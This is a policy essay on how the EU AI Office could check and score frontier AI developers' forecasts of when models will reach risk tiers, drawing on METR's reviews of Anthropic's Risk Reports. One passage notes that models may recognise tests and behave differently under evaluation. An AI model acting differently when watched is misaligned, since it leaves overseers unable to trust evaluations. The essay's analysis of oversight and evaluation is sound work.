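The AI Office cannot check a tier estimate against an outcome as clear as an insurer's yearly solvency ratio. Whether a model has passed a risk tier is a judgment, usually made by the same developer that made the forecast. Scoring a forecast is simple once the AI Office knows the outcome, but the scores mean little until there are many forecasts.

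### What the AI Office can use

The AI Office gets unredacted access to each signatory's Framework and to every update, with a changelog. But the changelog doesn't have to repeat the old figures, and "access" could mean a link to the current version. If a company replaces "12 to 24 months" with "6 to 12 months" and notes only that progress has been faster than expected, nobody can score the first estimate without a copy of the earlier version. The AI Office needs to save every version as soon as it gets access.

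Model Reports give supervisors evidence of whether a model reached the forecast tier. Under the Code, as Samwald and colleagues drafted it, a signatory reports all test results relevant to systemic risk, how it ran and scored the tests, and how it tried to bring out the model's full ability. The signatory also includes at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's work from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. A supervisor who doubts that a model failed a hacking test can read some of its attempts.

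But a model that a company uses only internally, as Anthropic intends with Model 2, doesn't need a Model Report. If such a model is the first to pass a tier, the evidence would have to come from the Framework, which must take internal models into account.

Signatories' monitoring of models already in use also provides evidence. They also keep detailed descriptions of their tests for at least ten years after a model's launch, long enough to check even an estimate that looks far ahead. The AI Office can request their records of key decisions.

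The AI Office can also use the enforcement powers it has had since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, and under Article 92 of the Act it can evaluate a model itself to investigate systemic risks or when the information it has is not enough to judge compliance. It is less clear how far this power extends to models that a company uses only internally.

### Scoring one estimate

Suppose a developer gives a 10% chance of having a model above its current highest cyber tier within 6 months, 50% within 12 months and 80% within 24, and it has one in month 5. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, which was also used to score the forecasts about OpenAI's risk ratings. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst.

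All three statements have come true, so the scores are (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81, (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25 and (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. Other crossing dates would have produced these scores:

| First model above the tier | 10% within 6 months | 50% within 12 months | 80% within 24 months | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 5 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.37 |
| Month 9 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Month 18 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
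| After month 24 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.30 |

A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, so the middle column doesn't measure the developer's skill. Someone who answered 50% at all three horizons would always average 0.25, which would beat the developer's average if the crossing came in month 5.

A developer gets its best expected Brier score, where lower is better, by reporting the probability it believes. If it believes the chance is 30% and says so, its expected score is 0.21. If it says 10% to look less alarming, its expected score is 0.3 × 0.81 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.25. Saying 50% to look cautious also gives 0.25.

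The Code also allows plain ranges, which are harder to score. A developer that writes "1 to 60 months" will almost never be wrong. If the developer adds that it is 80% sure of its range, the AI Office can use an interval score, where lower is better. The score is the width of the range plus ten points for every month by which the outcome falls outside it. If the crossing happens in month 5, a range of 6 to 18 months scores 12 + 10 = 22, and a range of 1 to 60 months scores 59. The narrower range scores better even though the crossing fell outside it.

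The AI Office should also score every estimate when its horizon ends, including those where no crossing occurred. Early crossings are the first outcomes it learns about. If after a year it reviewed only those, developers' forecast dates would look too late even if they were right on average.

### How many estimates it takes

In the example, the developer gave the early crossing a 10% chance. The AI Office can't tell from one case whether the developer was unlucky or should have said 30%.

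A supervisor can learn little from four forecasts. Suppose the developer estimates a 10% chance of a crossing within 6 months for each of the Code's four compulsory risks, and the four outcomes are independent. If the estimates are right, there is a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of no crossing. If the true chance is 30% for each risk, three times the developer's estimate, there is still a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of no crossing.

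With forty independent forecasts of 10%, the AI Office could usually tell whether the true chance is 10% or 30%. It would expect 4 crossings if the developer is right and 12 if the true chance is 30%. If it treated 8 or more crossings as grounds for suspicion, it would wrongly suspect an accurate developer 4% of the time and miss the inaccurate one 6% of the time. One developer that issues four forecasts a year would need ten years to reach forty, while five such developers together would need two.

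But the forecasts aren't independent. One better training method can raise a model's scores in hacking, biology and AI research within the same few months, and developers that extend the same public trend will be wrong together. If every pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.2, forty forecasts carry as much information about the average error as 40 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.2) ≈ 4.5 independent ones, which is only slightly more than the four the AI Office started with.

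Supervisors could check a company's forecasts better if it also predicted many separate, nearer outcomes, such as a model's score on a particular test in six months. These outcomes are still correlated, but they arrive sooner and in larger numbers than tier crossings. More frequent tier forecasts would help less, because a company that forecasts every month is mostly forecasting the same event again.

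### Finding the cause of a miss

The AI Office can learn more from a single wrong forecast by rerunning the developer's old calculation with the actual figures, much as an insurer can rerun last year's model.

Suppose the developer's best model succeeded half the time at hacking exercises that take an expert 16 hours, and its next tier started at 128 hours, three doublings away. The developer assumed each doubling would take four months, so it forecast reaching the tier in month 12. A new model reached it in month 5. The developer then retested the old model with better tools and found that it could already do 32-hour exercises.

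| Calculation | Doublings needed | Months per doubling | Crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 3 | 4 | Month 12 |
| With the corrected starting point | 2 | 4 | Month 8 |
| With the actual pace as well | 2 | 2.5 | Month 5 |

Four of the seven months came from poor testing and three from faster progress. Unless the developer tests more thoroughly, poor testing will distort its next estimate too. Failing to predict the faster progress is more excusable, but the developer should now use the faster pace or explain why it won't last. This comparison is possible only if the developer has kept the old model and the old exercises.

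Such findings can inform the safety margin that a signatory applies under Measure 4.1 of the Code when it judges whether a model's risk is acceptable. The margin takes account of uncertainty in the signatory's assessments. The Code's examples include tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability and the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Testing underestimated the model in the table by half, so until its testing improves, the developer could reasonably treat its 128-hour tier as reached once a model measures 64 hours.

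The Code doesn't require anyone to keep a record of that accuracy. It doesn't specify which assessments count as similar, and because the phrase is only an example, a signatory could choose a margin without consulting any history. The yearly review of the Framework covers whether the company followed it and whether it suits the next 12 months, but not whether earlier tier estimates were accurate.

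Anthropic's policy has a similar gap. In each Risk Report, Anthropic reviews changes to its safeguards, decisions to use new models internally, and missed goals from its safety roadmap, but it has not committed to comparing its earlier statements about the pace of progress with what happened. The AI Office receives every signatory's estimates, so it is the only body that could keep the record for the whole industry.

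### Deciding whether a model has crossed a tier

All of this assumes that everyone agrees the crossing came in month 5, but in practice the developer decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate, and the officer also decides how to interpret the policy.

A company in this position can make its forecast come true. If it estimated that a model would reach the tier in 12 months and one did so in month 10, it could run two more months of tests before declaring that the model had reached it. The delay needn't be dishonest, because borderline results do need more tests.

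Companies can also redefine the tier, as Anthropic did several times in 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, his review of the company's August report, Mowshowitz expects Anthropic and other leading developers to change or otherwise get around a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and to act as if a model had crossed it if the model is plainly dangerous but technically below the line. That may be sensible risk management, but it makes the written tier a poor guide to what the company will declare.

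A risk-tier estimate also depends on which measure it uses. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on the company's general capability index, which he takes to be about a month of progress. On a test of how well models can stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. A tier estimate based on the research test would have shown much more movement than one based on the index, which would have hardly changed.

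A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic says models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and lists this as a limitation of its misalignment assessment. A developer that relies on test scores could then be late to record that a model has crossed into a higher risk tier.

Assessments of whether a developer has crossed a risk threshold can differ widely, as they have for Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted assessment.

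| When Anthropic crossed its threshold | Who takes this view, and why |
|---|---|
| Possibly by 15 July 2026 | METR, from the private version of the Risk Report and internal data |
| By 6 November 2026 | Cotra, from METR's public finding that progress had doubled |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, from what it expects of future models |
| No released model has crossed it | Anthropic on Mythos 5.2, in an assessment it called uncertain |

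Suppose a developer in Anthropic's position had said on 1 January 2026 that it had a 30% chance of crossing the threshold by the end of September. The forecast's Brier score would be 0.49 if the crossing happened by 15 July and 0.09 if it happened in November. The choice of date changes the score more than most improvements in forecasting would.

Cotra also offers a way to cross-check the pace. If computing power keeps tripling each year, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of threefold to reach the 81-fold gain that Anthropic counts as double speed. That is three triplings, or three times the usual rate, though Cotra allows a range of two to three times. She assumes that researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally, so researchers' work has to speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Because new ideas get harder to find, she puts the present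 figure at perhaps ten.

Anthropic's staff reported an average of about twelve in informal polls, which she considers surprisingly close to the estimate of ten. The match is weak support because that estimate depends on a very simple model. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that employees answered the polls with emoji reactions on Slack and that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

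### Safeguards activated as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards meant to keep it from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold for these safeguards, but it had not concluded that the model had.

A forecast that Anthropic would have a model above that threshold by the middle of 2025 would have no clear result. A question about whether the company would activate the safeguards would resolve as yes, but the answer depends partly on how cautious the company is. Two developers with equally capable models could activate safeguards a year apart.

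The AI Office could record when the developer first couldn't rule out that a model had reached the tier and when it first concluded that one had. The earlier date matters more for planning, because that is when the company needs the safeguards. The later one is the better test of a forecast about capability. If a developer gave a 50% chance of reaching the tier within 12 months, couldn't rule out a crossing from month 8 and confirmed it in month 15, only the earlier date would fall within the forecast period.

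Testing schedules make the date even less certain. Signatories run lighter tests at points they choose, such as after a certain time or amount of training. If a model passes a test in month 8 but was last tested in month 5, nobody knows whether it crossed the threshold within 6 months. A test at each forecast horizon would remove the doubt.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

A developer can act on its own tier estimate and so change the outcome it forecast, whereas an insurer's stress test does not affect share prices. If a developer estimates a 50% chance of passing the threshold for its biological risk tier within 12 months, but its safeguards will take 18 months, it has good reason to slow down. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* includes filtering hazardous biological and chemical data out of the training material to limit the capability itself.

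If the developer does this and no model crosses the tier in 12 months, the 50% may still have been a good estimate of what would have happened otherwise. Scoring it as too high would penalise the company for acting on its own forecast. A forecast can also bring the predicted event forward. For example, a forecast that AI will soon automate research might lead a company to put more staff and chips into that work.

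The AI Office can partly solve this by asking for the development plan behind the estimate. If the company then filters its data or postpones a training run, the AI Office can set that forecast aside instead of scoring it. The company would have to record the change at the time, since otherwise any developer whose forecast failed could claim afterwards that it had changed course. But setting forecasts aside would shrink an already small sample and remove the cases in which the developer took the danger most seriously.

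### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

The most complete outside checks so far are METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports. METR reviewed statements about present risk and the pace of progress, not tier estimates, but an outside reviewer of tier estimates would face the same problems.

In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low, but not with the argument for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone, but agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. A supervisor who checked only the outcome would have marked the February report as correct and missed the faulty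 evidence.

The next review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was much lighter and was based only on the internal version of the August report. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic had said, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it made no redactions, and its feedback led only to minor changes that didn't affect the review's conclusions.

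For the November assessment, METR had far more access. According to Bot Mutiny, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic during those eleven weeks, and METR took no payment beyond free use of the models. Brinsa reports that METR's staff saw internal training data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates on which most employees got access to each one. Those dates are valuable for checking a tier estimate because the estimate also covers unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that including unreleased models raised the measured speed-up from about 1.7 times to 1.9.

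With this access, METR could compare Anthropic's public statement in August, that the acceleration was below a factor of 2, with what the company had written privately. Brinsa reports that Anthropic's private central estimate was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also wrote privately that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration and that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Press coverage such as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the public message that the work was not yet moving twice as fast.

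In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the assessment, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but disagreed about how confidently Anthropic could place itself below the threshold. This matters for a tier estimate because a company can be right that its models are safe today but wrong about how close they are to the next tier.

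METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not offered the chance, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal", in words Brinsa quotes. METR had seen the redacted evidence, but much of it had several plausible interpretations, and METR wrote that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to put it together.

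### What would make estimates checkable

An estimate is easier to check if the question is fixed when the developer answers it. In METR's older sample Framework, the cyber tier describes attacks with the sophistication and scale "typically associated with nation-state cyber operations". Reasonable people could disagree for years about whether a model had reached it. A supervisor could instead ask for the probability that, by 1 December 2027, the company will have a model, released or not, that succeeds at half of a named set of 128-hour exercises under a stated testing procedure. The AI Office could ask for the probability at 6, 12 and 24 months each time, so that it could compare forecasts across companies and years.

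The tier definition also has to stay the same until the forecast's last horizon has passed. A company could still rewrite its tiers when it learns more, but for two years it would report its position under both the old and new definitions, which would mean testing some models twice. Old tests also become less informative as models master them, so the company could keep the old test for scoring its forecasts while basing its safeguards on a better one.

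Someone other than the developer should decide whether the event happened. The AI Office could do this itself or appoint evaluators. Anthropic's rules for its own external reviewers are a reasonable starting point. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company. They see the report with only legally necessary redactions and publish their views, including whether the public redactions were justified.

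Evaluators also need the right to publish findings the developer dislikes. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review. When outside evaluators test a model already on the market, the Code lets the company hold back their findings for at most 30 business days, barring exceptional cases. That rule doesn't cover models used only internally, which may be the first to cross a tier's threshold.

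Finally, the AI Office could publish the scores. Developers would mainly object on grounds of secrecy, and the objection has some force. Anthropic, for example, redacted details from METR's assessment that it said were commercially sensitive. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to Brinsa.

A published score can reveal the forecast behind it. If it is public that a company crossed a tier within 6 months, anyone who sees its Brier score of 0.81 can work out that it had put the chance at 10%. The AI Office could avoid this by publishing an average over all four risks and several years. It could also delay publication until every forecast horizon has passed, since a rival gains much less from learning what a company expected two years ago. Developers could still object that old forecasts show how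 they reason about progress, but that is a weaker reason for secrecy than protecting current training methods.

Developers also have legal reasons to be vague. If a company forecasts a 50% chance of reaching a risk tier within a year and then lacks the safeguards for that tier in month 8, anyone who sues it can use the forecast to prove that it foresaw the danger. Investors might complain if it gave the AI Office and the market different dates. Under the Code, information about future developments is subject to change and reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but there is no equivalent provision for a forecast that turns out wrong.

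The AI Office could announce that it won't treat a missed estimate as a breach in itself. If it punished developers whose forecast dates turned out to be too late, they would protect themselves by giving very early dates or very wide ranges, which would make the estimates less useful for planning safeguards. The Office could still act against a company that left an estimate in its Framework after the company's own tests had shown that the date was wrong.
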